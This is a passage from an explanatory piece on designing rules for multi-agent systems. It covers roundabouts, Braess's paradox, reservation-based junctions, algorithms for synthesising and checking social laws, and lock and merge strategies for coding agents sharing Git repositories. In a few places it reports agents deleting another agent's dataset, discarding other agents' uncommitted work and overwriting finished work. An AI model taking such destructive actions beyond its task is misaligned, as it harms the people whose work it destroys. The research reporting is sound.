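Persaud, Retting and colleagues tested how replacing junctions with roundabouts affected crashes in *Safety Effect of Roundabout Conversions in the United States* (2001). Authorities often rebuild a junction after an unusually bad few years, when crashes would probably have fallen anyway. The researchers therefore used each site's own record and that of similar junctions to estimate how many crashes it would have had without a roundabout. Crashes still fell substantially below this estimate, and crashes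 with injuries fell most. *Public Opinion and Traffic Flow Impacts of Newly Installed Modern Roundabouts in the United States* (Retting, Luttrell and Russell, 2002) found that delays also fell where roundabouts replaced stop signs, and that public support grew once people had used them.

Roundabouts are not best everywhere, because they need land and a heavy stream from one direction can leave drivers at the next entrance with no gap to enter. Traffic lights can reserve time for those drivers. But the conversions show that a rule that seems to force a choice between safety and speed may just be a poor rule, as the robots' fixed loop was.

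### When closing a road makes everyone faster

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which an extra road slows every driver down. Closing that road restricts where drivers may go but shortens every driver's trip, even if there are no collisions to prevent.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. Two of the roads are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of drivers using it. The other two are wide and always take 45 minutes.

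| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | *T*/100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | *T*/100 |

With only these roads, the drivers split evenly. Each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody can save time by changing routes.

Now the authorities open a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. The narrow road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 drivers use it, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road to B. For the same reason, every driver who reaches A takes the shortcut and then the narrow road from B. Both narrow roads now carry 4,000 cars, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who avoids the shortcut needs 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to stop using it.

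Closing the shortcut brings every trip back to 65 minutes and saves the group 1,000 hours each morning. Asking drivers not to use it would probably fail, because a single driver who cheated while everyone else complied would get to End in about 40 minutes.

The closure also comes close to the best result a planner could achieve. A planner with complete control over the drivers would send 500 of them through the shortcut and divide the rest evenly between the two original routes. The 500 would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. A toll on the shortcut worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time would produce the same split. Compared with the closure, this split would save drivers less than 20 seconds on average, and 3,500 of them would have a slower trip.

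But the benefit of closing the shortcut depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the trip takes 40 minutes with the shortcut and 55 without it, so closing it would add 15 minutes to everyone's trip. The two times are equal at 3,000 drivers. Above that number, closing the shortcut helps until traffic reaches 9,000 drivers, when the narrow roads are so crowded that drivers have no reason to use it and closing it makes no difference. A rule that closed the shortcut only at busy times would therefore be better than a permanent closure.

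The example assumes that drivers know the travel times, care only about their own, and travel whether or not the shortcut is open. If some would rather stay home than drive for 65 minutes, the comparison changes.

### Reserving a slot at a junction

If computers drive the cars, a junction can use rules that people could not follow. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, designed such a system and described it in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008).

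No car may enter the junction without a reservation. To request one, an approaching car sends its size, speed, expected arrival time and intended direction to the program that manages the junction. The program divides the junction into small squares and calculates which ones the car would occupy at each moment. If no other car has reserved any of those squares for the same moment, the program grants the request. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and tries again.

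Reservations save time even at an otherwise empty junction. If a traffic light alternates between 30 seconds of red and 30 of green, a car that arrives at a random time has a one-in-two chance of meeting a red light and then waits 15 seconds on average. Its expected delay is therefore 7.5 seconds, while with a reservation it would not wait at all. In busier traffic, reservations also let cars from different directions pass through gaps that a light would leave unused. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, delays were far shorter with reservations than with traffic lights, and cars in moderate traffic hardly had to slow down.

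These results come from simulations in which cars follow their reserved paths accurately and messages arrive reliably. Each car needs a safety margin around it, and larger margins leave room for fewer cars. A car that breaks down in the junction is a serious danger because others may already be crossing at speed. Pedestrians and human drivers cannot make reservations. Dresner and Stone proposed a version that keeps traffic lights for human drivers, but every green light for a human blocks space that automated cars could otherwise reserve.

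Later work showed that first come, first served can be a bad rule. *Paradoxes of Reservation-Based Intersection Controls in Traffic Networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives examples in which reservations cause more delay than traffic lights. Suppose a car on a side street makes its request just before a group of ten cars on the main road. If it goes first and each of the ten loses 3 seconds, the group loses 30 seconds in total. Waiting for the group to pass might have delayed the single car by only 20 seconds. Levin and colleagues also show that making a junction easier to cross can lead drivers to choose routes that are worse for everyone, as the shortcut did in Braess's network. A designer who improves one junction therefore has to check the effect on the whole network.

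### Where the comparison with software agents holds

Braess's network can also describe computing jobs. Suppose 4,000 jobs each have two stages. Each stage can run on a shared machine, which slows down as more jobs use it, or on a private machine, which always takes 45 minutes. If the shared machines behave like the narrow roads, agents that choose for themselves will use them for both stages and take 80 minutes. Limiting each job to a shared machine for only one stage has the same effect as closing the shortcut and reduces the time to 65 minutes.

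The Swedish case also applies to AI agents. Twenty agents can use either of two file formats equally well if they all use the same one. After a year, the operator may have hundreds of programs that read only the chosen format, so switching would cost far more than it would have on the first day. A designer therefore needs to estimate the cost of changing a convention as well as the cost of following it.

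Reservations may suit software better than cars, because a program can stop instantly while a car needs room to brake. But Dresner and Stone's manager can predict a car's path from its speed and direction, whereas an agent built on a language model may announce that it will edit one file and then have to change five.

### Where it fails

A driver must pass a test, and a number plate links the car to somebody who is answerable for it. An operator can start an agent without any comparable test, and can replace its model overnight while keeping the same account name. When Wales changed its speed limit, the drivers were much the same before and after. With agents, a new model may alter the results as much as a new rule does, so the operator should avoid changing both at once.

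Drivers also have a reason to be careful when no police are watching, because someone who ignores a red light may die in the crash. The agent that deleted another agent's dataset to make room for a package lost nothing and completed its own task. Designers of agents therefore cannot assume the caution that road rules rely on, and a limit that works moderately well on a road could fail among agents unless something other than self-preservation backs it up.

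The harm also differs, because a road death is permanent, while an operator can often restore a deleted file from a backup. A designer therefore cannot use the exchange rates from speed limits, such as 125,000 hours for a life, to decide how much delay to accept to protect a file. Those rates are more relevant where an agent can do something irreversible, such as send a confidential document to a stranger.

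Software agents act much faster than drivers. An agent with a faulty plan can delete thousands of files before anyone looks at the log, so a rule that depends on people noticing and correcting mistakes is weaker than it is on a road. But speed also makes rules easier to test. An operator can give the same tasks to agents under two different rules and compare the results within days, while Wales needs years of collision data to evaluate a rule. The operator can also repeat the test under identical conditions, which no road authority can do.

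The fact that AI agents can be copies of one program makes the largest difference. With the shortcut closed, Braess's trip takes 65 minutes only if drivers split evenly between the two routes. If all 4,000 drivers are copies of one program with the same information, they may all choose the route through A. The narrow road then takes 40 minutes and the whole trip 85, longer than the 80 minutes with the shortcut open. If every copy notices that the route through B was empty and switches to it the next day, the trip takes 85 minutes again. Closing the shortcut would therefore not be enough, and the operator would also have to assign routes or make each copy choose at random.

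Copying also makes some rules easier to change, because an operator can update every copy of a program at once and no copy will revert out of habit. By contrast, the average Swedish driver slipped back to the left at least once after the switch, according to Baldwin. But an operator can update only the agents it controls, so if agents from other companies use the same files or junctions, somebody still has to get them all to change together, as Sweden did by stopping the traffic.

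## Finding and checking a rule by computation

A designer can check a simple rule by thinking through what might happen, as with the two robots in the corridor, but this soon becomes unreliable. If four cars each need three moves to cross a junction, they can make those moves in 369,600 orders, and a rule that fails in only one of them is still unsafe. A computer can search such possibilities far more thoroughly and can also look for a rule the designer hasn't thought of.

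To find a rule, a program needs a list of the possible states, the actions available to each agent, the results of those actions and the agents' goals. It must then produce restrictions under which every agent can reach its goal whatever permitted actions the others take, or show that no such restrictions exist.

### Why finding a law is hard

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to such a problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody knows a method that always finds a solution in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

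The difficulty arises, for example, in a building with 30 narrow corridors. Robots cannot see into a corridor before they enter it, so a corridor is safe only if the law makes it one-way. Each robot can reach its destination through any of three corridors, if that corridor runs in the right direction. One robot might reach its destination if corridor 4 runs east, corridor 9 runs west or corridor 17 runs east.

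The designer can easily check a proposed set of directions by looking at just three corridors for each robot. But there are more than a billion possible sets, and a direction that helps one robot may block another. This puzzle is a version of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A program that could always find useful laws quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also identified conditions under which a program can find a law in polynomial time. Having few goals and short plans helps. If an agent can reach each of a few goals with a plan that covers only a few states, a program can list every combination of such plans, one for each goal, and for each combination consider the law that forbids everything the plans don't use. Tightening a law never adds possible results to an action that is still lawful, so if any law makes these plans work, this one does.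 The list stays manageable if the number of goals and the length of the plans are fixed, but it can become exponentially long if either grows with the system.

More subtle laws are not necessarily harder to find. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) let a law's conditions refer to what agents can bring about. For example, a law could let a robot enter a corridor only if it can get out again whatever the other agents do. They proved that finding a law of this kind is still NP-complete, because whenever one exists, there is also one short enough to check quickly.

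In Galimullin and Kuijer's model, a law that forbids an agent every action in some state does not apply to that agent there, so the agent may do anything. This could surprise a designer, because adding a ban can remove all of the law's restrictions on an agent in that state.

Sometimes no set of bans is enough, and the designer has to give an agent a new ability. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) describes two robots that carry an oxygen tank from a salon to a patient's room. The three areas form a circle, and the tank moves only if both robots push it the same way. One robot can only go left, so they have to cross a balcony that is too warm for the tank. Forbidding them to enter the balcony would leave the tank in the salon. The designer can instead enable that robot to go right and forbid the other to go left until they have reached the patient. Deciding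 whether a limited set of such changes can achieve a goal is also NP-complete.

### Using a planner to find failures

Checking a law is easier than finding one, and designers can do it with existing programs called planners, which search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planner's input lists each action's preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and effects (facts the action makes true or false).

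Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, use a planner to look for a way in which lawful behaviour can go wrong. Their method has three steps:

1. Make a private copy of the world for each agent, and one shared copy.
2. Let each action change the agent's private copy as if the agent were alone, and the shared copy as it would with everyone present.
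3. Set the planner the goal that every agent succeeds in its private copy while something fails in the shared one.

The failure can be an action whose precondition no longer holds, or an agent that waits forever. The planner also chooses the order in which the agents act, so it can arrange the worst possible timing. If it finds a solution, the designer has a step-by-step example of how the law fails. If it proves that no solution exists, and each agent can reach its goal when alone, the law is what Karpas and colleagues call robust.

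Robustness is stricter than usefulness in one respect. A useful law must leave each agent at least one plan that works, whereas under a robust law every lawful plan that would work for an agent on its own must also work when the other agents are acting too. An agent can then choose any of these plans without considering the other agents. But the basic version assumes that the other agents are pursuing their own goals. To protect against agents that lawfully obstruct each other, Karpas and colleagues merge all the other agents into one whose goal is already satisfied, so that it is free to do anything the law allows, and then run the same check.

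They demonstrate the method at a junction where four cars arrive from four directions and each wants to go straight on. A designer proposes a rule, runs the planner and revises the rule after each failure:

| Rule | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| No rule | Cars collide |
| Wait until the next square is free | Cars inside the junction block each other |
| Also give way to a car on the right | Four cars arrive together and all wait forever |
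| Only cars from the north and south give way, and no car enters a blocked junction | No failure |

Each check took a fraction of a second. The result covers four cars that each cross once, so it doesn't show that the rule would work in continuous traffic. A steady stream of cars going east and west could keep a car from the north waiting indefinitely. The designer would have to add more cars to the model to detect this.

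A version of the paper on Karpas's website also reports tests on 66 standard planning problems, adapted so that each agent had its own goal. The planner solved 63 of them within five minutes each, most in under a second. These problems had no social law, so the planner only had to find a failure. Proving that no failure exists can take much longer, and the tests provide little evidence of how long.

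The original method handles only facts that are true or false, such as whether a square is free. *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings* extends checking to quantities. A designer would need this for a rule about disk space, where each of two downloads may fit alone but not together.

### Searching for a law automatically

*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) replaces the designer in this cycle with a search program. The program starts with no bans and runs the check. If the planner finds a failure, the program tries adding a ban and runs the check again.

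The program uses failures to choose what to ban. Any law that works must forbid at least one action in the sequence that led to the failure, since otherwise the agents could repeat it. If a system has 800 possible actions and a failure involves 30 of them, the program has 30 bans to try next rather than 800. It can also discard any law that stops an agent acting alone from reaching its goal, along with every stricter version.

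The most successful version of the search also counted how often each action appeared in failures, giving double weight to actions that came before the failure. It then favoured laws that banned the actions with the highest counts. This let it apply information from one proposed law to another.

Nir and colleagues tested eight versions of the program on 91 problems, with half an hour for each search. The best version solved 18, and the eight together solved 22. For four of the 22, the program showed that no suitable law exists. Of the 33,559 laws it sent to the planner, all but 83 had a failure.

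Some of the laws were much longer than necessary. For one problem about planes carrying passengers, one version returned a law with 142 bans and another returned a law with 29. A designer can shorten such a law by lifting each ban in turn and restoring it only if the check then fails. One pass is enough to make the law minimal, because a ban that had to be restored will still be necessary after other bans are lifted. But a minimal law may still have more bans than the shortest one.

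The program can also only ban an agent from an action, such as driving from one place to another, in all circumstances. It therefore cannot express the rule that finally worked at the four-way junction, because that rule lets a car enter or not depending on where the others are. Each car there has only one route, so banning any part of it would strand the car, and the program would report that no law exists. Nir and colleagues suggest that future work add rules about waiting.

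### Finding the law with the highest value

The search stops at the first law that works. A designer who has assigned values and costs can instead look for the best law by integer programming, a standard method for finding the whole numbers that maximize or minimize a total while satisfying a list of inequalities.

Ågotnes's message system had four possible corrections and seven properties that the designer wanted. To write it as an integer program, let *x* be 1 for each correction that the law makes and 0 for the others, and let *y* be 1 for each property that the law secures. The program then maximises

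sum of (value × *y*) − sum of (cost × *x*)

The inequalities encode what each property requires. The system keeps returning to the "sent" state only if the law corrects both the idle sender and the hanging receiver, so the *y* for that property cannot exceed either of those two *x*'s.

A solver can rule out many laws without scoring each one. Suppose it has already found the law worth 137. Correcting both the stuck message and the lost message costs 108, and all seven properties together are worth 216, so a law that makes both corrections can be worth at most 216 − 108 = 108. That is less than 137, so the solver can discard all four such laws at once. With 40 possible corrections instead of four, the same calculation would eliminate about 275 billion laws.

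Integer programming can still take exponentially long on difficult problems. Writing the inequalities may also be hard, because somebody has to work out which combinations of corrections secure each property. In a large system there may be too many combinations to list.

### Laws as covers of bad outcomes

Simple inequalities are enough to express what the law must do for the three factories that share a river, because on each of the three days it must ban at least one factory from dumping. Shi and Naumov show that the same idea works for any system in which all the agents act once and at the same time. In such a system, a law prevents every bad outcome if and only if, for each bad outcome, it bans at least one of the actions that produce it.

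This makes law design equivalent to a well-studied problem about hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points with loops drawn around some groups of them. Here each point is an action, and each loop contains actions that together produce a bad outcome. The designer has to find a vertex cover, which is a set of points that includes at least one from every loop.

A program can quickly check whether a set of bans is a cover and whether any of the bans is unnecessary. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, but some fast methods come within a known factor of it. One picks a bad outcome that the law doesn't yet prevent, bans every action in it, and repeats until no such outcome is left. With *k* agents, each outcome involves at most *k* actions, and any successful law must ban at least one of them. The result therefore has at most *k* times as many bans as the smallest cover.

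For the three factories, this method bans all nine combinations of factory and day, which closes every factory and is three times the minimum number of bans. Lifting unnecessary bans afterwards leaves three. Shi and Naumov prove that guaranteeing a factor even slightly smaller than the number of agents is NP-hard, assuming a well-known conjecture in complexity theory. The guarantee therefore becomes weaker as the group grows, although the actual result may be much better than the guarantee.

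Their model lists bad outcomes but not the agents' goals, so a designer who wants every factory to stay open has to add that requirement. In an integer program, that requirement is one more inequality per factory, which limits the factory to two bans. The designer can also give the bans different costs. If a ban costs 5 for factory A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the lowest-cost way to keep all three factories open is to ban C on two days and B on the remaining day, at a total cost of 4.

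Shi and Naumov also show why a law sometimes has to treat agents differently. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and the outcome is bad if they match. If every ban applies to both agents, the only way to prevent a match is to ban both heads and tails. Banning heads for one agent and tails for the other prevents a match and leaves each agent one permitted choice. A traffic light similarly stops cars from the east and west but lets the others go.

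### Laws that always leave someone responsible

Preventing every bad outcome may take more bans than a designer wants to impose. Shi and Naumov therefore consider a weaker requirement: whenever a bad outcome occurs, at least one agent must be responsible for it. They call a law that meets this requirement gap-free. An agent is responsible if it broke the law, or if everyone obeyed the law but this agent had a lawful action that would have prevented the outcome whatever lawful actions the others took.

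For the factories, one ban is enough to ensure that someone is responsible if the fish die. Suppose the law's only ban is on A dumping on day 1. Either B or C can then save the fish by dumping on day 1, because A will not be dumping that day. If all three dump on day 1 anyway, A is responsible because it broke the law. If all three dump on day 2, B and C are responsible because each could have chosen day 1. Without the ban, no factory could be sure of saving the fish by its choice of day, so nobody would be responsible if they died.

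The single ban leaves the factories more freedom than the three bans needed to rule out the fish's death. They can agree on a schedule that suits their production, and if they can't agree, B or C can still prevent the harm on its own. But the fish can die while every factory obeys the law, so a gap-free law is a poor choice where the harm is irreversible. It can also distribute blame oddly. If all three dump on day 2, A isn't held responsible, although it dumped as much as the others, because there was no day when it could be sure of saving the fish.

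Finding the smallest gap-free law is at least as hard as finding the smallest law that prevents every bad outcome. Shi and Naumov show that the same fast methods also find a gap-free law, guaranteed to have at most *k* times the minimum number of bans for *k* agents.

### When actions have uncertain results

The methods so far assume that the state and the agents' actions together determine the result. Fernandez and colleagues check laws where results are probabilistic. Their two-stage method calculates alpha-robustness, the fraction of an agent's guaranteed utility that it is sure to keep.

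In the first stage, the program treats each agent as if it were alone. For every state, it calculates the highest expected reward the agent can get from there and lists all the lawful actions that achieve it. In the second stage, an imaginary controller chooses actions for all the agents at once, but only from these lists, to make one agent's expected reward as low as possible. The program repeats this search for every agent.

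The four-square grid, where two agents earn a point each for swapping corners, is small enough to work through by hand. In a variation invented for this example, each move fails one time in ten and leaves the agent where it was. An agent leaves the grid when it reaches its goal, and a point earned later is worth slightly less, just enough to make agents prefer the shortest route.

An agent alone on the grid is sure to arrive eventually, so its guaranteed utility is almost exactly 1. Without a law, the first stage lists two equally good opening moves for each agent, one towards each free corner. In the second stage, the controller sends both agents to the same corner. Both moves succeed, and the agents collide, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If only one move succeeds, the controller can still cause a collision later, which raises the total chance of a collision to about 85%. Each agent's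 guaranteed utility therefore falls to about 0.15.

Under a clockwise law, each list contains a single move, so the controller has nothing to choose. The agents now collide only if one completes both its moves before the other has left its starting corner, which has a probability of about 1.7%.

| Moves | Worst expected reward without a law | Worst expected reward under the clockwise law |
|---|---|---|
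| Always succeed | 0 | 1 |
| Fail one time in ten | About 0.15 | About 0.98 |

The clockwise law is therefore still much better than no law, but its guarantee is no longer perfect. If the agents could see each other, also requiring each one to wait until the next corner is empty would remove the remaining risk.

The program must list every best action in the first stage, because leaving one out could cause it to miss the most harmful combination. Computers usually calculate expected rewards only approximately, so the calculated rewards of two equally good actions may differ slightly. Fernandez and colleagues therefore keep every action that could be best given the possible error. This may understate an agent's guarantee but never overstates it.

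The second stage is the harder one for large groups, because the controller must track all the agents together. Ten agents on a grid of 100 squares have 100¹⁰ combinations of positions if agents can share a square. Fernandez and colleagues tested the method with only two agents and left the automatic search for laws in such environments to future work.

### Rules that depend on history

Alechina and colleagues study rules that forbid different things at different moments, as a traffic light does, unlike the fixed rule of a one-way corridor. Such a rule has a memory, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state determines what the rule forbids, and the memory moves to a new state after each step.

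The alternating rule at the two-car junction needs a memory with two states, and a different car must stay in each. Each car can therefore cross safely on every second step.

A rule based only on the cars' positions could not give both cars this assurance. In any position, at most one car can go safely, and only if the rule forbids the other from going. If the permitted car chose to stay, the positions would never change and the other car would wait forever. Under the alternating rule, the other car gets its turn even if the first one stays.

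Alechina and colleagues compute such rules by adding an imaginary player whose only move at each step is to choose which actions to forbid. If this player has a strategy that guarantees the designer's goal, that strategy is the rule. For a simple goal, such as that one car can always cross, the computing time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, *n*. Goals with more layers can take far longer. An example is the goal that some agents have a plan such that, whatever plan certain others adopt, a third group can respond. Each extra layer can add another exponential, so the time might grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is already about 18 quintillion when *n* is 6.

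Limiting the cost of each step does not raise this bound. If no step may cost more than 50, the program removes from the player's choices every set of prohibitions that costs more than 50, then solves the problem as before. It can find the lowest limit that works by repeatedly halving the range of possible limits. At the junction with the ambulance, forbidding both cars to move would cost 101, so the search needs at most seven rounds.

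There may be no best rule for minimising the average cost. Alechina and colleagues prove this with a two-state system in which the goal is to keep returning to one of the states. A rule whose memory has *n* conditions can achieve this goal at an average cost of 1/*n* per step, so adding memory always lowers the average.

A rule with finite memory cannot have an average cost of zero. It can count only a limited number of steps before it has to forbid something again, so its prohibitions recur at some minimum rate. A rule with unlimited memory could double the gap between prohibitions each time, waiting one step, then two, then four. It would forbid something only about 20 times in the first million steps, and its average cost would approach zero even though the prohibitions never stopped.

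A rule with finite memory can still come within any chosen margin of the lowest average. Alechina and colleagues prove this for goals that require a group of agents to be able to secure some outcome over time, such as always being able to cross again. In the two-state example, a margin of 0.01 requires a memory with 100 conditions, so a smaller margin makes the rule more complicated.

### The model these methods require

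All of these methods start from a description of the agents' actions and their effects. A warehouse designer can often write one, because the robots move in only a few ways and the floor plan is fixed. Designers of agents built on language models usually can't. For example, an agent that types commands into a computer has no short list of possible actions, and the effect of a command depends on the installed software, the existing files and what other programs are doing.

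A bad rule can pass the check if the model is incomplete. If the model had included installing packages but not clearing folders, the planner could not have found the failure in which Xie and colleagues' agent deleted another agent's dataset.

Other methods need different information that is just as hard to supply. Shi and Naumov's approach requires the designer to specify which combinations of actions are bad. Five agents with ten possible actions each have 100,000 combinations, even if each agent acts only once. Fernandez and colleagues assume that the probabilities and rewards are known and that every agent follows a plan that would be best if it were alone. A language model doesn't reliably choose the best plan, and its goal may be stated in words, without numerical rewards. They mention that the method could allow for agents that fall short of the best plan by a known amount, but that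 amount is also unknown for a language model. Learning from trial and error could replace some of the missing calculations, but it typically finds one good plan, while the method needs all of them.

Even a complete list of actions may not be enough to make checking fast if the agents have to know what they and others are permitted to do. Galimullin and colleagues show that a program can check in polynomial time whether a given change achieves a goal when their model leaves out such knowledge, but there is probably no polynomial-time method when the model includes it.

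A designer can make the problem smaller by modelling only the tools through which the agents affect each other. For example, suppose agents can change shared files only through a tool that opens, saves and closes them. A planner can then check the possible orders of these three operations for a given number of agents and files, whatever text the language model writes. The result holds only if the agents have no other way to change the files, such as a command line.

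A rough model is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the planner finds a sequence of actions in which two agents clash, the designer can run that sequence on copies of the real files and see whether the clash occurs. If it finds none, the designer has no particular sequence to test, and the planner may have missed a clash because the model leaves out an action.

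## Rules for agents that work on the same files

Conflicts between coding agents are easier to measure than most because programmers' tools record every change. Most software projects keep their files in Git, a program that stores a history of saved changes, called commits. An agent usually works on a branch, a separate line of commits, and then opens a pull request, which proposes adding the branch to the project's main version. Researchers can later try merging two pull requests to see whether they clash, and test whether the combined program works.

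To merge two branches, Git finds the latest version they share and compares each branch with it. If only one branch changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what those lines should contain.

### Lost work, duplicated work and clean merges that fail

Agents that share a folder can destroy each other's unfinished work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a Claude model to translate Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programs, into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his account of some agents running Git commands that set aside or discard every uncommitted change in the folder, including changes other agents were still making.

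An agent can also overwrite another agent's finished work because it mistakes that work for an error. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had two agents take turns on the same code. When their tasks competed for the same passage, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. Across all tasks, showing agents the history of edits raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, because agents often compared an earlier edit with their own instructions, took it for a failed attempt and replaced it.

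Duplicated work is harder to notice. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, in which large groups of agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its manual. In one run, agents planning different parts of the work built the same things more than once, and the program grew to 54 packages, including three for SQL, the database query language. A later version of the system produced a program with nine packages.

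A rule about who may edit which file does little to prevent duplicate work, because duplicate pull requests usually change different files. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles. In 79.6% of these pairs, the two pull requests changed none of the same files.

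Two changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. In an example from Mediratta and colleagues, one agent writes a function that returns a list, and another writes code that expects a dictionary from it. Git reports no conflict because the agents changed different lines, but the program fails.

### How often coding agents conflict

Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work on 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request and so could have conflicted with it. In a separate collection of 577,045 pairs of concurrent pull requests, only 7.38% changed any of the same files.

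Conflicts were measured directly by replaying 716 pairs of pull requests in Git. Conflicts occurred in 119 of the 601 pairs (19.8%) in which the same agent product had written both pull requests, and in 48 of the 115 pairs (41.7%) in which different products had written them.

Most of the gap in these figures arises because some products have high conflict rates even with themselves. From those rates alone, Subramanian and colleagues would expect 37.4% of the mixed pairs to conflict. They do not claim from the figures that agents from different makers clash twice as often. When they compared one pair of each kind within the same 60 repositories, the rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078). The replay also cannot be used to estimate how often concurrent pull requests conflict in general, because they deliberately included far more mixed pairs than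 occur in practice.

Huang (2026), in *ATM*, cites a larger dataset in which 27.67% of more than 107,000 simulated merges of agents' pull requests produced a conflict.

Subramanian and colleagues also found that among 5,936 pairs of merged pull requests that changed the same source file, only 21.1% conflicted, and Git could merge the rest. A ban on editing a file that another pull request was already changing would therefore have held up nearly four mergeable pairs for every conflict it prevented.

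Such a ban would also miss many conflicts. In the replay, 79 of the 167 conflicts were between pull requests that had no changed file in common. This happens because a pull request lists only the files it changes itself, but its branch may have started from a newer version of the project than the other branch did. Git compares both branches with the older version they share, so it also counts the changes that the newer branch inherited. Subramanian and colleagues managed to rebuild 48 of these 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 merged cleanly. Updating branches before merging them should therefore remove many conflicts that no lock would prevent, although updating an old branch can itself cause a conflict with the main version.

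### Locks, waiting and starvation

An agent must take a file's lock before changing the file, and other agents have to wait to change it until the first agent releases the lock. This prevents two agents from changing the file at once, but the wait can be long. A database program typically holds a lock for milliseconds, whereas an agent built on a language model may hold one for minutes while it reads, plans and writes.

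Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes early experiments at Cursor in which agents of equal rank chose tasks from a shared file, with a lock on the file so that no two took the same task. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would. They held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without taking the lock. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that giving the agents more instructions did not help.

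Extra agents achieved so little because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. If a task takes an hour and the agent needs the lock for 24 minutes of it, the group can finish at most one task every 24 minutes, however many agents it has. That is the output of two and a half agents working without waiting.

Agents that lock several files can also deadlock, for example if one holds file A and needs file B while another holds B and needs A. Requiring every agent to take locks in the same order prevents this, but an agent often learns which files it needs only after it has started.

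According to Daniel Vaughan (2026), *CoAgent* tested locks on ten workloads in office software and server management. Agents with locks finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another, and there were 0.81 deadlocks per trial. The usual alternative, optimistic control, lets agents work without locks but rejects a change if the data has changed since the agent read it. This was 0.93 times as fast as working one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. Repeating a rejected database operation takes almost no time, but a language model may have to redo several minutes of work. *CoAgent*'s method notifies agents of clashes so that they can repair their work. It was 1.40 times as fast as working one after another and used 1.15 times as many tokens. None of the workloads involved writing code.

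Starvation is milder than deadlock because the lock keeps becoming free, but some other agent always gets it first. Having agents queue for the lock prevents this. A lease, a lock that expires unless the agent renews it, prevents a crashed agent from blocking the others indefinitely.

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested leases with grite, a tool of Sarkar's own that records agents' tasks and leases inside Git. Up to 32 agents chose tasks from a shared pool under three arrangements. With 32 agents, the results were:

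| Arrangement | Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone did not prevent most of the duplicated work because they only stop two agents from doing the same task at the same time. Once the first agent releases the lock, another can take it and do the task again. In a separate run with more competition for tasks, Sarkar counted 128 cases of starvation with locks alone and 12 when agents also had the record, presumably because the agents stopped queuing for finished tasks.

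These agents were scripted programs that always backed off when they could not get a lock, and their tasks were abstract units rather than real code. The experiment shows why a designer needs a task record as well as locks, but the percentages may differ greatly for language models.

### Claims on parts of a file

Since most pairs of pull requests that change the same file merge cleanly, a rule that covers only part of a file could avoid much of the waiting. Huang's system, ATM, decides before agents write anything. Each agent declares the change it intends to make. A program called an adapter divides the file into parts, such as functions, and lists what each part depends on. A broker, which follows fixed rules rather than a language model's judgment, then compares the declarations:

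- If the changes are independent, both agents may proceed.
- If the broker has a fixed method for combining the changes, it combines them.
- If one change depends on the other, the agents go one after the other.
- If the broker cannot tell, it blocks the change until the agent describes it more precisely.

A separate program writes the approved changes, so no agent writes to the shared file directly. One agent could change the code that formats dates while another changed the code that calculates tax in the same file. But if the tax calculation used the formatted date, the agents would have to take turns.

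Somebody has to build an adapter for each kind of file, and the reference adapters so far cover TypeScript and Python. Agents also need to know what they will change before they start. The method does not apply to agents that work on separate copies of a project. Huang tested it mainly on 20 constructed scenarios and three recorded cases of agents editing the same file, and concludes that it is feasible but does not claim that it is better than the alternatives.

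### Merging simultaneous edits automatically

Agents don't have to wait for each other if software merges their edits as they type. The usual method is a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. It gives each inserted character a unique ID and a position relative to its neighbours, so every copy of the file ends up with the same text whatever order the edits arrive in.

No insertion gets lost, but the resulting program may not work. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, the file will contain both and may not compile. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) cites results from an earlier system, CodeCRDT, which made some tasks 21% faster and others 39% slower. Between 5% and 10% of CodeCRDT's merges produced code whose parts did not work together.

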